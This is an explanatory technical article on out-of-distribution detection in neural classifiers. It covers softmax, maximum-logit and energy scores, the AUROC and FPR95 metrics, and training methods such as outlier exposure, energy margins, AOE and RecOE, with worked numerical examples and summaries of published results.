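# Training classifiers to reject unfamiliar inputs: outlier exposure, self-supervised objectives and logit normalization

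## Why classifiers are confident about inputs they have never seen

A classifier, today usually a neural network, learns from labelled examples to sort each input into one class from a fixed list. In use, it also receives inputs that belong to none of those classes, and out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising them. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, give the example of a network that distinguishes types of skin lesion and, in a clinic, receives a photograph of a different skin condition or of skin with no lesion. An ordinary classifier names a lesion type anyway, often with high probability. A detector should flag the photograph first so that a doctor can look at it.

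Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) gave a network trained on these photographs a picture of a house number from another collection, SVHN. The network assigned one of the ten classes a probability of 0.99, although none of them fits. A genuine CIFAR-10 photograph got 1.0. This example is somewhat extreme but not very unusual. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) found that a CIFAR-10 network's top probability averaged 0.949 over a whole test set of CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.800 over one of house numbers.

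### Logits and softmax

For an input $x$, the last layer of a classifier with $k$ classes produces $k$ numbers $f_1, \dots, f_k$, one per class. These are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{f_j}}$$

Softmax divides each class's exponentiated logit, which is always positive, by the sum of them all, so the probabilities add up to one for any input. A CIFAR-10 network therefore has to divide all of its probability among ten classes even when the picture shows a house number. Its output for "truck" is best read as the probability that the picture shows a truck, given that it shows one of the ten classes. As Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) note in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, the top probability among $k$ classes cannot fall below $1/k$. With ten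 classes the minimum is 10%, which occurs only when all ten logits are equal.

Equal logits are rare, and the exponential magnifies small differences. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 2, the tenth class gets 45% of the probability. It gets 94% if its logit is 5, and 99% if its logit is 7. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of the overconfidence they saw to the exponential's fast growth. When they fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

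Training also pushes the network toward high confidence. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. It keeps shrinking as the correct logit's lead over the others grows, so the logits tend to grow during training. This growth is the starting point for logit normalization. *ADS-C* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose median top probability on the evaluation images exceeds 0.99999. No term of the loss involves house numbers or anything else outside the ten classes, so the network's output on them is whatever the learned function happens to give. Hein and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks, a common family, confidence approaches one as an input moves far from the data in almost any direction.

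### Which inputs count as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source and classes as the labelled training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests nearly 40 methods on common data, formally defines one distribution as OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the other has almost none. That definition could also cover blurred photographs of dogs if every dog in the training set was sharp, so for image classification the benchmark uses the label to decide what is OOD. An apple or a mountain is OOD for a CIFAR-10 network, but a blurred dog is not, because dogs are one of the training classes.

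The blurred dog is a case of covariate shift, a change in how familiar classes look. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls the appearance of new classes semantic shift. A good system rejects the new class and still classifies the dog, whereas a detector that reacts to odd-looking pictures rejects both. In this literature, "OOD" usually means a new class unless otherwise specified.

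New classes differ in how new they are. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count two other sets of object photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, as near-OOD. Handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes are far-OOD, because both their content and their low-level statistics differ plainly from the training photographs. On ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes cover so much that closeness in meaning is hard to judge, they grouped the test sets by how well detectors actually did on them, so "near" there means little more than "hard". (The neighbouring field of open-set recognition usually draws its unknowns from held-out classes of the same dataset, according to Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*.)

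Far-OOD inputs are often easy to reject, but a classifier can be more confident about them than about inputs closer to its training data. The network that Hein and colleagues trained had a mean confidence of 0.800 on house numbers and 0.764 on CIFAR-100 photographs, which are more like the images it was trained on.

### Three scores and a threshold

A detector consists of a scoring function $S(x)$, which gives each input a single number, and a threshold $\lambda$ (*One Model, Many Behaviors*, 2026). If high scores mean "familiar", the detector accepts $x$ when $S(x) \ge \lambda$ and rejects it otherwise. Some papers flip the sign so that high scores mean "unfamiliar", but the method is otherwise the same. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold from ID data alone so that a high fraction of familiar inputs passes, and 95% is the customary figure.

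The oldest of the scores in common use is softmax confidence, the largest of the class probabilities, also known as maximum softmax probability or MSP:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the probability of the predicted class as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and it still serves as one. They had noticed that this probability is misleading at face value but useful for ranking inputs. Their CIFAR-10 network gave photographs of scenes a mean confidence of 72%, far too high for pictures that fit no class. Yet a random CIFAR-10 test photograph received higher confidence than a random scene about 95% of the time. The digit classifier gave noise images 91% confidence, but still ranked a random digit above a random noise image 90% of the time. The ranking gets much worse when the unfamiliar data resembles the training data. A part-of-speech tagger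 trained on newspaper text gave words from weblogs a mean confidence of 93%, and the ranking was right only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Softmax confidence also confuses two kinds of doubt. If a photograph fits two very similar classes equally well, with logits of 10 for both and 0 for the rest, each gets about 50%. The confidence is low although the picture is thoroughly familiar. ImageNet has many such look-alike classes, which led Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, to skip the softmax and use the maximum logit:

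$$S_{\text{ML}}(x) = \max_i f_i$$

In the example, the maximum logit stays at 10. Using it as the score raised the share of correctly ranked pairs, averaged over five kinds of OOD data, from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a set of scene photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the gain was only 0.14 points. On one kind of random noise, the ImageNet figure fell from 89% to 79%. Researchers still use the maximum logit for comparison. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025) compare it with their own score, which adds in some of the other large logits.

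The third score, energy, uses all the logits. Liu and colleagues define it, leaving out a temperature setting that they fix at 1, as

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{f_i}$$

The minus sign is a convention from physics, and it means that familiar inputs have low energy. Detectors therefore compare the negative energy, $S_E(x) = -E(x)$, with their threshold, so that a higher score again means a more familiar input. Negative energy behaves like a smoothed maximum logit. It is never smaller than the maximum logit and exceeds it by at most $\log k$, which is about 2.3 for ten classes.

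A line of algebra connects the three:

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{ML}}(x) - S_E(x)$$

Softmax confidence thus depends only on the gap between the top logit and the negative energy, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves it unchanged. The house number had a negative energy of 7.11 and a confidence of 0.99, which implies a top logit of about 7.10. The CIFAR-10 photograph had a negative energy of 11.19 and a confidence of 1.0, which implies a top logit of about 11.19. The top logits differ by about four, but the confidences differ by only 0.01.

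Training can make the overall level of the logits informative about whether an input is familiar. In its direct effect on the logits, a training step on a labelled photograph raises the correct class's logit and lowers the others by the same total. Once the correct class leads, this increases the negative energy, both for that photograph and for others like those in the training set. The classifier is not trained on house numbers, so they get no such increase directly. Liu and colleagues describe energy as theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs, which seems too strong for an ordinary classifier. Adding the same amount to all the logits of a given input leaves the cross-entropy loss unchanged, so the loss alone does not determine their level. Whether energy separates ID from OOD inputs has to be tested by experiment.

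### AUROC and FPR95

Experiments need a way to grade a score, and two measures dominate. Take ten images and their softmax confidences:

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.94, 0.55 |
| Five OOD | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the detector scores a random ID input as more familiar than a random OOD input, so it does not depend on a threshold. A useless score gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. In this example, there are 25 pairs of one ID image and one OOD image. Each of the first four ID images scores higher than all five OOD images, which makes 20 correctly ordered pairs. The fifth, at 0.55, scores higher than only the OOD image at 0.30. The detector therefore orders 21 of the 25 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 84%.

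FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. As Liu and colleagues use it, it is the share of OOD inputs that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs. With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold drops to 0.55. Four of the five OOD images then pass, which gives an FPR95 of 80%. Lower is better, so this is a very poor result for a detector with a respectable AUROC, and it is caused by a single low-scoring ID image. Real test sets have thousands of images, and the threshold can exclude the lowest-scoring 5% of ID images, but FPR95 still depends heavily on the low end of the ID scores.

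One score can be better than another on FPR95 but worse on AUROC. On Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, replacing softmax confidence with energy cut the FPR95 for images of house numbers from 48.49% to 35.59%, but also lowered the AUROC from 91.89% to 90.96%. Averaged over six OOD datasets, FPR95 fell from 51.04% to 33.01%, while AUROC rose by only about one percentage point.

FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers treat the same kind of input as "positive". Hendrycks and colleagues, in the 2018 paper that introduced outlier exposure, treat OOD inputs as the positives. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the OOD inputs, and their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected at that threshold. On the ten images above, catching all five OOD images takes a threshold just over 0.90, which wrongly rejects one of the five ID images. The FPR95 is therefore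 20%, whereas treating ID inputs as the positives gives 80% for the same scores.

For softmax confidence on a CIFAR-10 network tested with house numbers, the outlier exposure paper reports an FPR95 of 28.8% and the energy paper reports 48.49%. Both used wide residual networks, and their AUROCs are nearly equal at 91.8% and 91.89%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC does not change when the positive and negative classes swap roles, so most of the gap in FPR95 probably comes from which class each paper treats as positive. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), Becktor, Schöller and colleagues complain that papers cite one another while switching between the two definitions without explanation. They place the energy paper and the original logit normalization paper among those that count accepted OOD inputs as false positives. *Enhancing Deep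 Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does the same, but Zhang and colleagues still treat OOD as the positive class.

A detector in use applies one threshold to every input, which neither measure quite describes. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested two existing detectors on CIFAR-10, each with one threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images. ODIN, which adjusts the softmax and slightly perturbs the input, accepted 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet images and 50.9% of house numbers. SNGP, which replaces the output layer with one sensitive to distance, accepted 14.1% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 5.0% of the house numbers, so a detector's performance on one kind of OOD data is evidently a poor guide to its performance on another.

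When OOD inputs are rare, most rejections can be mistaken even if the detector catches every OOD input. For example, if 10 inputs in 1,000 are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of the other 990 wrongly rejects about 50, compared with the 10 it should reject.

### Changing the score or changing the network

Softmax confidence, maximum logit and energy are post-hoc methods when used on a trained network without retraining it. The alternative is to change the training so that the network's outputs better separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls these two approaches training-agnostic and training-driven. They can be combined freely, and energy can be either, because Liu and colleagues also built a training loss from it.

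Training a classifier to reject unfamiliar inputs only partly builds rejection into it. The retrained network still outputs $k$ logits and names a class for every input, so somebody has to choose a score and a threshold before it can reject anything. In the overview by Salehi and colleagues, the score for both outlier exposure and self-supervised training is plain softmax confidence. Training changes the numbers used to compute the score, so a threshold chosen for the old network may no longer suit the new one.

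Three ways of training a classifier to reject unfamiliar inputs have drawn particular attention. Outlier exposure trains the network to spread its probability evenly over its classes when given auxiliary outliers, which are data from outside those classes. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) still describes training on stand-in out-of-distribution samples as a widely adopted strategy. Self-supervised objectives add a pretext task whose labels come from the data itself, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, in the hope that the network will learn more about its classes than it needs to tell them apart. Logit normalization, which uses no extra data or task, divides the logits by their length inside the training loss so that the network cannot lower the loss just by making them larger.

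## Outlier exposure: teaching a network to be unsure on other data

Outlier exposure (OE) keeps the ordinary training on labelled examples and also trains the network to give every class equal probability on a set of auxiliary outliers. These outliers need no labels because they all have the same target. They stand in for the unfamiliar inputs a classifier will receive in use, which nobody knows in advance, so OE is useful only if the low confidence extends to kinds of data that the network never trained on.

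### The objective and one training step

For classification, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[H(U;\,p(x'))\big]$$

The left-hand term is ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over the labelled data. In the right-hand term, $x'$ is an auxiliary outlier, $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $k$ classes a probability of $1/k$, and $H$ is the cross-entropy from $U$ to the network's prediction:

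$$H(U;p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i = \log\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{f_i} - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i$$

The last expression follows from the definition of softmax, so the outlier loss is the negative energy minus the average logit. This difference has its minimum, $\log k$, when all the logits are equal.

$\lambda$ sets how much the outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. They chose these values using validation outliers, such as random noise and training images whose squares had been shuffled, and kept $\lambda$ low enough that classification accuracy hardly changed.

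A training step on CIFAR-10 starts with a batch of labelled photographs and a batch of outliers. (Liu and colleagues, who adopted the same settings, used 128 photographs and 256 outliers.) The same network computes logits for both batches. The total loss is the average cross-entropy over the photographs plus 0.5 times the average outlier loss over the outliers. The training program then uses the gradient of this total to adjust the network's weights.

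Take a classifier with three classes and an outlier whose logits are 4, 1 and 0:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
| Gradient of the outlier loss | 0.603 | −0.287 | −0.316 |

The negative energy is 4.07 and the average logit is 1.67, so the outlier loss is 2.40. Its minimum is $\log 3$, about 1.10. The gradient with respect to each logit is the probability minus one third. Training moves the logits against the gradient, which lowers the top one and raises the other two. If a step of size one were applied directly to the logits, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, they would become about 3.70, 1.14 and 0.16, and the top probability would fall from 0.936 to 0.904. The gradient shrinks as the probabilities become more equal and is zero when each is one third.

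In practice the step changes the weights, so it also shifts the output for other images with similar features. The method depends on this side effect, because its purpose is to make the network reject outliers it was not trained on. The same effect can also lower confidence on familiar photographs. Suppose the network cannot distinguish a certain outlier from labelled photographs of class 1, and the two appear equally often in their batches. The combined loss is then smallest when class 1 gets a probability of $(1+\lambda/3)/(1+\lambda)$, or about 0.78. The network still classifies the photographs correctly, but with less confidence than if it had been trained without outliers.

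### Forerunners

The loss predates outlier exposure by about a year. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) added to cross-entropy a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the prediction. This divergence equals $H(U;p) - \log k$, which is 1.30 instead of 2.40 in the example. Subtracting the constant $\log k$ doesn't change the gradient, so the two losses train a network identically.

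Lee and colleagues first tried the penalty with a single, narrow set of outliers. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as the outliers and set the threshold to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The share of house numbers it rejected rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but the share of Tiny ImageNet photographs, which were not among the outliers, fell from 13.6% to 9.9%. The reverse arrangement worked far better. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the outliers, the share of Tiny ImageNet that a house-number classifier rejected rose from 49.0% to 100%. House numbers look so unlike photographs of objects that the CIFAR-10 network could probably recognise them by some cue that Tiny ImageNet lacks. Lee and colleagues proposed training a second network to generate outliers close to the familiar data.

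Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, used the same outlier term, without a separate weight, under the name Entropic Open-Set loss. They also observed that the feature vector from which the network computes its logits tended to be shorter for unfamiliar inputs. If the output layer adds no constants, a feature vector of zero makes every logit zero, which minimises the outlier loss. But other vectors can minimise it too, and the loss does not require familiar inputs to have long ones. Their second proposal, the Objectosphere loss, therefore adds a penalty that shrinks the feature vectors of outliers toward zero and another that keeps those of labelled examples above a chosen length.

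Hendrycks and colleagues' main change was to use large, varied collections of real images and text as outliers, where Lee and colleagues had relied on generated ones. They also kept one setting for all test data, whereas Lee's group had tuned its networks separately for each kind of test outlier.

### The experiments of 2018

For the CIFAR and house-number classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. They used ImageNet-22K, which covers about 22,000 classes, for classifiers of larger images, and sentences from Wikipedia articles for text classifiers. They kept the test data separate from all of these outliers and did not use the test data for tuning.

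They trained each CIFAR network, a wide residual network, normally for 100 epochs (passes through the labelled data) and then fine-tuned it with outliers for 10 more. So short a run used only about 1% of the 80 million images, and limiting the supply to 50,000 made almost no difference. The text classifiers, small recurrent networks, trained for five epochs and then for two with outliers. The detection score was plain softmax confidence throughout. Mean AUROC over the test sets, in percent, changed as follows:

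| Classifier trained on | Auxiliary outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3 | 97.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1 | 87.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9 | 92.2 |
| Places365 scenes | ImageNet-22K | 66.5 | 90.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups posts | Wikipedia sentences | 82.7 | 97.7 |
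| TREC questions | Wikipedia sentences | 82.1 | 99.3 |
| SST film reviews | Wikipedia sentences | 61.6 | 89.3 |

Fine-tuning with outliers reduced accuracy only slightly. The CIFAR-10 network's error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27%, while the share of familiar images it wrongly rejected when catching 95% of OOD images fell from 34.9% to 9.5%. Training with outliers from the start improved both results, with an error rate of 4.26% and 6.15% of familiar images wrongly rejected. The main experiments used fine-tuning only because it takes less time and sometimes less memory.

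Three of the eight test sets for CIFAR-10 raise these averages because they consist of random noise or computer-drawn blobs, on which the fine-tuned network was nearly perfect. The gains were smaller when the unfamiliar data resembled the training data. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the CIFAR-10 network improved from 87.9% to 93.3%, while the CIFAR-100 network improved only from 75.4% to 75.7% on CIFAR-10 images. Even with a large outlier collection, the scene classifier improved only from 61.5% to 63.1% on photographs from 69 other categories of scene. Researchers have since changed the networks, the outliers and the test sets, so the table is best read as the record of one experiment in 2018.

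Hendrycks and colleagues also found that the outlier loss itself, $H(U;p)$, was a better score for these networks than softmax confidence, which uses only the largest probability although the training evens out all of them. The lower an input's loss, the more unfamiliar it was counted. On CIFAR-10, switching to this score barely changed mean AUROC (97.8% to 97.9%), but on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, mean AUROC rose from 92.2% to 95.5%. Much of that gain came from Gaussian noise, where AUROC rose from 76.5% to 97.1%.

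The uniform target is specific to classifiers. In its general form, outlier exposure trains a model on its original objective plus a loss chosen to suit the detector. For example, PixelCNN++ is a generative model that estimates how probable an image is. After training on CIFAR-10, it assigned higher probabilities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs, and its AUROC for detecting house numbers was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues raised the AUROC to 75.8% by fine-tuning the model with a ranking loss, which penalises it unless a familiar image gets a higher log-probability than an outlier by a fixed margin.

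### An extra class for unknowns

A more obvious way to use outliers is to give them their own class. The network gets one more output and is trained with ordinary cross-entropy, with the outliers labeled as the extra class. The probability of that class can then serve as the detection score. Many object detectors already use a "background" class in this way, for image regions that contain nothing of interest.

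For an outlier, the loss is $-\log p_{k+1}$. If the example outlier, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, gets a fourth logit of 0 for the reject class, that class receives 1.7% of the probability and the loss is 4.08. Training raises the reject logit and lowers the other three, the largest one most, but those three don't have to become equal. With a reject logit of 10, the reject class gets 99.7% of the probability and the loss is close to zero, even if the original logits are still 4, 1 and 0.

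Dhamija and colleagues object that a reject class makes the network gather all unfamiliar inputs in one region of its feature space, even those that resemble a known class. They illustrated this with a small network that reduces each image to two numbers, so that its features can be plotted. They trained it to classify handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the reject class. When they tested it on Devanagari characters, most landed in the reject region, but many overlapped with the digits, and the network gave some of those a high probability of being digits. Hendrycks and colleagues also remark, without giving figures, that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive than those with uniform targets, even when trained on the same kind of outliers.

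More recent results are more favorable to the reject class. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared plain outlier exposure with OCL, which assigns outliers to an extra class. On CIFAR-100, OCL had a higher AUROC for both near-OOD data (88.9% against 88.3%) and far-OOD data (83.7% against 81.4%). On ImageNet-200, a 200-class part of ImageNet, it was slightly behind on near-OOD data and 1.6 points ahead on far-OOD data. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was lower, at 93.8% against 94.6%. The geometric objection may be sound, but it does not seem to matter much for detection in these tests.

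### Margins on the energy

Outlier exposure evens out an outlier's logits without fixing their level. Three logits of 10 and three logits of 0 both give the minimum loss, although their negative energies are 11.10 and 1.10. For a detector that uses energy as its score, it makes sense to train the energy directly. Liu and colleagues keep the cross-entropy on labelled data and replace the uniform-target loss with two squared penalties:

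$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x'))^2\big]$$

This loss has a weight of 0.1. The best margins for CIFAR-10 were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, so the loss penalizes a labelled photograph if its energy is above −23 and an outlier if its energy is below −5. Before fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 photograph from the previous section had an energy of −11.19, so its penalty would be about 139. An outlier with the energy of the house number, −7.11, would have a penalty of about 4.5. The loss would therefore at first mainly raise the logits of familiar photographs.

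For an outlier whose energy $E$ is below the margin $m_{\text{out}}$, the gradient with respect to logit $i$ is $2(m_{\text{out}}-E)\,p_i$. A gradient descent step therefore lowers every logit, the largest one most, until the energy reaches the margin and the gradient becomes zero. For a labelled photograph, the energy loss raises the logits instead.

The two losses can treat the same outlier differently. The outlier with logits 4, 1 and 0 has a softmax confidence of 0.936, but the energy loss would not penalize it because its energy, −4.07, is already above −5. An outlier with three logits of 10 has the lowest possible uniform-target loss, yet its energy penalty would be about 37. A network trained with one loss may therefore perform poorly when used with the other loss's score.

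Liu and colleagues got better detection from the energy loss than from outlier exposure, using the same outliers and training settings for both. On CIFAR-10, the share of OOD images accepted at the usual threshold fell from 8.5% to 3.3%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 58.1% to 47.6%, and AUROC rose from 85.2% to 88.5%. Accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. However, they fine-tuned each network only once. They also scored one network by softmax confidence and the other by energy, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the score.

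Later comparisons disagree about which loss is better. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Choi, Jeong and Choi, 2023) also used 80 Million Tiny Images and also found the energy loss better, with an AUROC of 96.8% against 95.7% on CIFAR-10. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found the uniform target better, by 97.5% to 90.9% on CIFAR-10 with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers, and by 81.6% to 79.9% on ImageNet-1K. The choice of outliers may explain the reversal, but the test sets differ too.

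Choi and colleagues also modified the energy loss to allow for an imbalance among the outliers. When they ran an ordinary trained network on its auxiliary outliers, its predictions fell much more often into some classes than into others. In street scenes, for instance, a network that labels every pixel often took pasted-in objects for road. They count these predictions to get each class's share $P_j$ of the outliers, and then measure how far a given outlier belongs to the over-represented classes:

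$$Z(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(x')\,\frac{P_j^{\gamma}}{\sum_{i} P_i^{\gamma}}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ controls how much the imbalance counts, and at zero $Z$ is always $1/k$. The penalty for an outlier becomes

$$Z\,\max(0,\;m_{\text{out}}+\alpha Z-E(x'))^2$$

so an outlier from a common class has to reach a higher energy and also counts for more. (The formula in the paper has the sign inside the hinge reversed, which would draw outliers toward low energy; the version here follows the paper's description.) With $\alpha$ at 10, an outlier with $Z = 0.3$ has its margin raised from −5 to −2, while one with $Z = 0.02$ has it raised only to −4.8.

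The correction also helps when the labelled data are uneven. In a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class has 100 times as many photographs as its smallest, the share of OOD images accepted fell from 33.8% to 30.6%, and classification accuracy rose from 74.5% to 76.2%. When Choi and colleagues reversed the weighting, so that rare classes counted for more, accuracy dropped to 64.2% and detection was worse than with no weighting. On the standard CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose classes are equal in size, the balanced loss changed AUROC by less than 0.1 percentage points.

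### The case against uniform targets

Wan and colleagues argue that a uniform target discards information about which classes an outlier resembles. They show that a small training step toward this target shrinks the difference between any two of the outlier's logits, an effect they call over-softening. A school bus looks more like a truck than like a cat, but in their illustration, a network trained with uniform targets places school buses closer to cats than to trucks.

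Their method, Adaptive Confidence Outlier Exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction. It divides the outlier's logits by a temperature $T$ and applies softmax:

$$q_T = \text{softmax}(f/T)$$

At $T = 1$ the target $q_T$ equals the prediction, and as $T$ grows it approaches the uniform distribution. One part of the outlier loss pulls $q_T$ toward uniform, and the other pulls the prediction toward $q_T$. The method learns a temperature between 1 and 10, either jointly with the weights or by alternating between the two. In a CIFAR-100 experiment, the temperature settled between 1.5 and 2 and then declined slowly. The detector does not use the temperature after training.

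For the outlier with logits 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives targets of 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100. In the alternating version, which holds the target fixed while the weights change, the gradient for each logit is its probability minus its target, which gives 0.200, −0.118 and −0.083. The downward pull on the top logit is a third as strong as under outlier exposure. The second logit also rises more than the third, the reverse of what happens with a uniform target.

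The theory behind this is weaker than it looks. The target changes with the prediction, and for any temperature above 1 the two match only when all the logits are equal. AOE therefore leads to the same uniform prediction as outlier exposure, but approaches it more gently. Wan and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gap between average confidence on familiar and unfamiliar data, but lowering that limit does not prove that the actual gap is smaller.

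The experiments do show an improvement. They used ResNet-18 networks and the OpenOOD v1.5 data, and the AUROCs below, in percent, are for the version that learns weights and temperature together:

| Familiar data | Near-OOD, OE | Near-OOD, AOE | Far-OOD, OE | Far-OOD, AOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 86.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | 84.5 | 85.6 | 88.2 | 89.2 |

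Most of the gains are about one point, and the far-OOD result on ImageNet-200 is still below the 90.1% that an ordinary network reached without outliers. The large gain, on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, shrinks to 0.8 points when a wide residual network replaces ResNet-18.

It is also doubtful that preserved resemblance explains that gain. As a control, Wan and colleagues gave the outliers random labels, which carry no information about what an outlier looks like. Random hard labels, with all the probability on one class, raised far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 81.4% to 83.6%, and random soft labels raised it to 84.1%. More than half of AOE's improvement there can therefore be achieved without any resemblance in the targets, although the results varied by a point or two between runs. Wan and colleagues expect little advantage when the outliers are far from all the known classes, because the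 softened targets are then nearly uniform.

### Separating features instead of outputs

All of these losses except the Objectosphere loss act on the logits or on quantities computed from them. The logits contain one number per class, while the feature vector they are computed from is often longer and may hold information that the classification does not use. Shen and colleagues therefore propose RecOE, which uses outliers to organise the features and sets no uniform target.

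RecOE learns two subspaces of the feature space, one for familiar data and one for outliers. A subspace here is a limited set of directions, 64 of them for CIFAR-10, in which features of one kind mostly vary. The method first scales each feature vector to length one and subtracts the average vector of the relevant kind of data, which gives $\hat z_j$. It then projects the result onto the subspace and measures what is left over:

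$$E_j(x) = \lVert \hat z_j - U_j U_j^{\top}\hat z_j \rVert^2, \qquad j \in \{\text{in},\,\text{aux}\}$$

The columns of $U_j$ are orthogonal directions that span the subspace. $E_j$ is a reconstruction error, not an energy, and it is small when the subspace describes the input well. The detection score is $E_{\text{aux}} - E_{\text{in}}$, which is high when the familiar subspace describes an input better than the outlier subspace does.

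Training adds three losses to the cross-entropy on labelled data. The first makes each subspace fit its own kind of data, either familiar images or outliers. The second penalises an image if the other kind's subspace describes it with an error below a set margin. The third discourages the two subspaces from sharing directions. Training updates the network's weights and the subspaces together, so the features become easier to separate. On CIFAR-10 the second loss mattered most. Removing it lowered AUROC from 98.7% to 94.6%, while removing the third lowered it by only 0.3 points.

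Compared with outlier exposure on the same data, RecOE raised mean AUROC from 97.5% to 98.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.6% to 91.1% on ImageNet-1K. The share of OOD images accepted on ImageNet-1K fell from 61.9% to 36.3%. Each epoch took 18% longer on CIFAR-10.

Much of the ImageNet gain seems to come from using features for the score. When Shen and colleagues left the network unchanged and learned only the subspaces, they got an AUROC of 88.2%. This is close to the 88.1% from Mahalanobis++, a post-hoc method that measures distances between features and uses no outlier data. Retraining the network along with the subspaces raised the 88.2% by about three points. The outlier subspace contributes little, since a version with only the familiar subspace reached 90.6%.

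RecOE did less well when familiar data and outliers came from the same source. Shen and colleagues trained on 100 ImageNet classes and used 800 others as outliers. The share of OOD images accepted still fell, from 69.2% to 63.6%, but AUROC dropped from 85.8% with outlier exposure to 80.8%. The outliers in this test share the photographic style of the familiar images and differ only in what they show, which leaves fewer differences for the two subspaces to capture. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that a new kind of input may not fit the outlier subspace better than the familiar one.

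## Why rejection learned on some outliers might carry over to others

Outlier exposure lowers a network's confidence on the auxiliary outliers, in the hope that its confidence will also fall on other kinds of unfamiliar input. The argument assumes that the outliers are too varied for any simple feature to separate all of them from the familiar data. To reject them, the network would then have to learn features that identify its own classes, such as the shape of a truck, rather than a signature of the outlier collection, such as a particular kind of image compression. If new kinds of unfamiliar input also lack those features, the network's confidence on them will be low too.

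Each premise can fail. A collection of everyday photographs contains nothing like a medical scan, the classifier may recognize the training outliers by an incidental cue, and a wolf shares most of a dog's features. A short derivation shows that the loss itself guarantees little.

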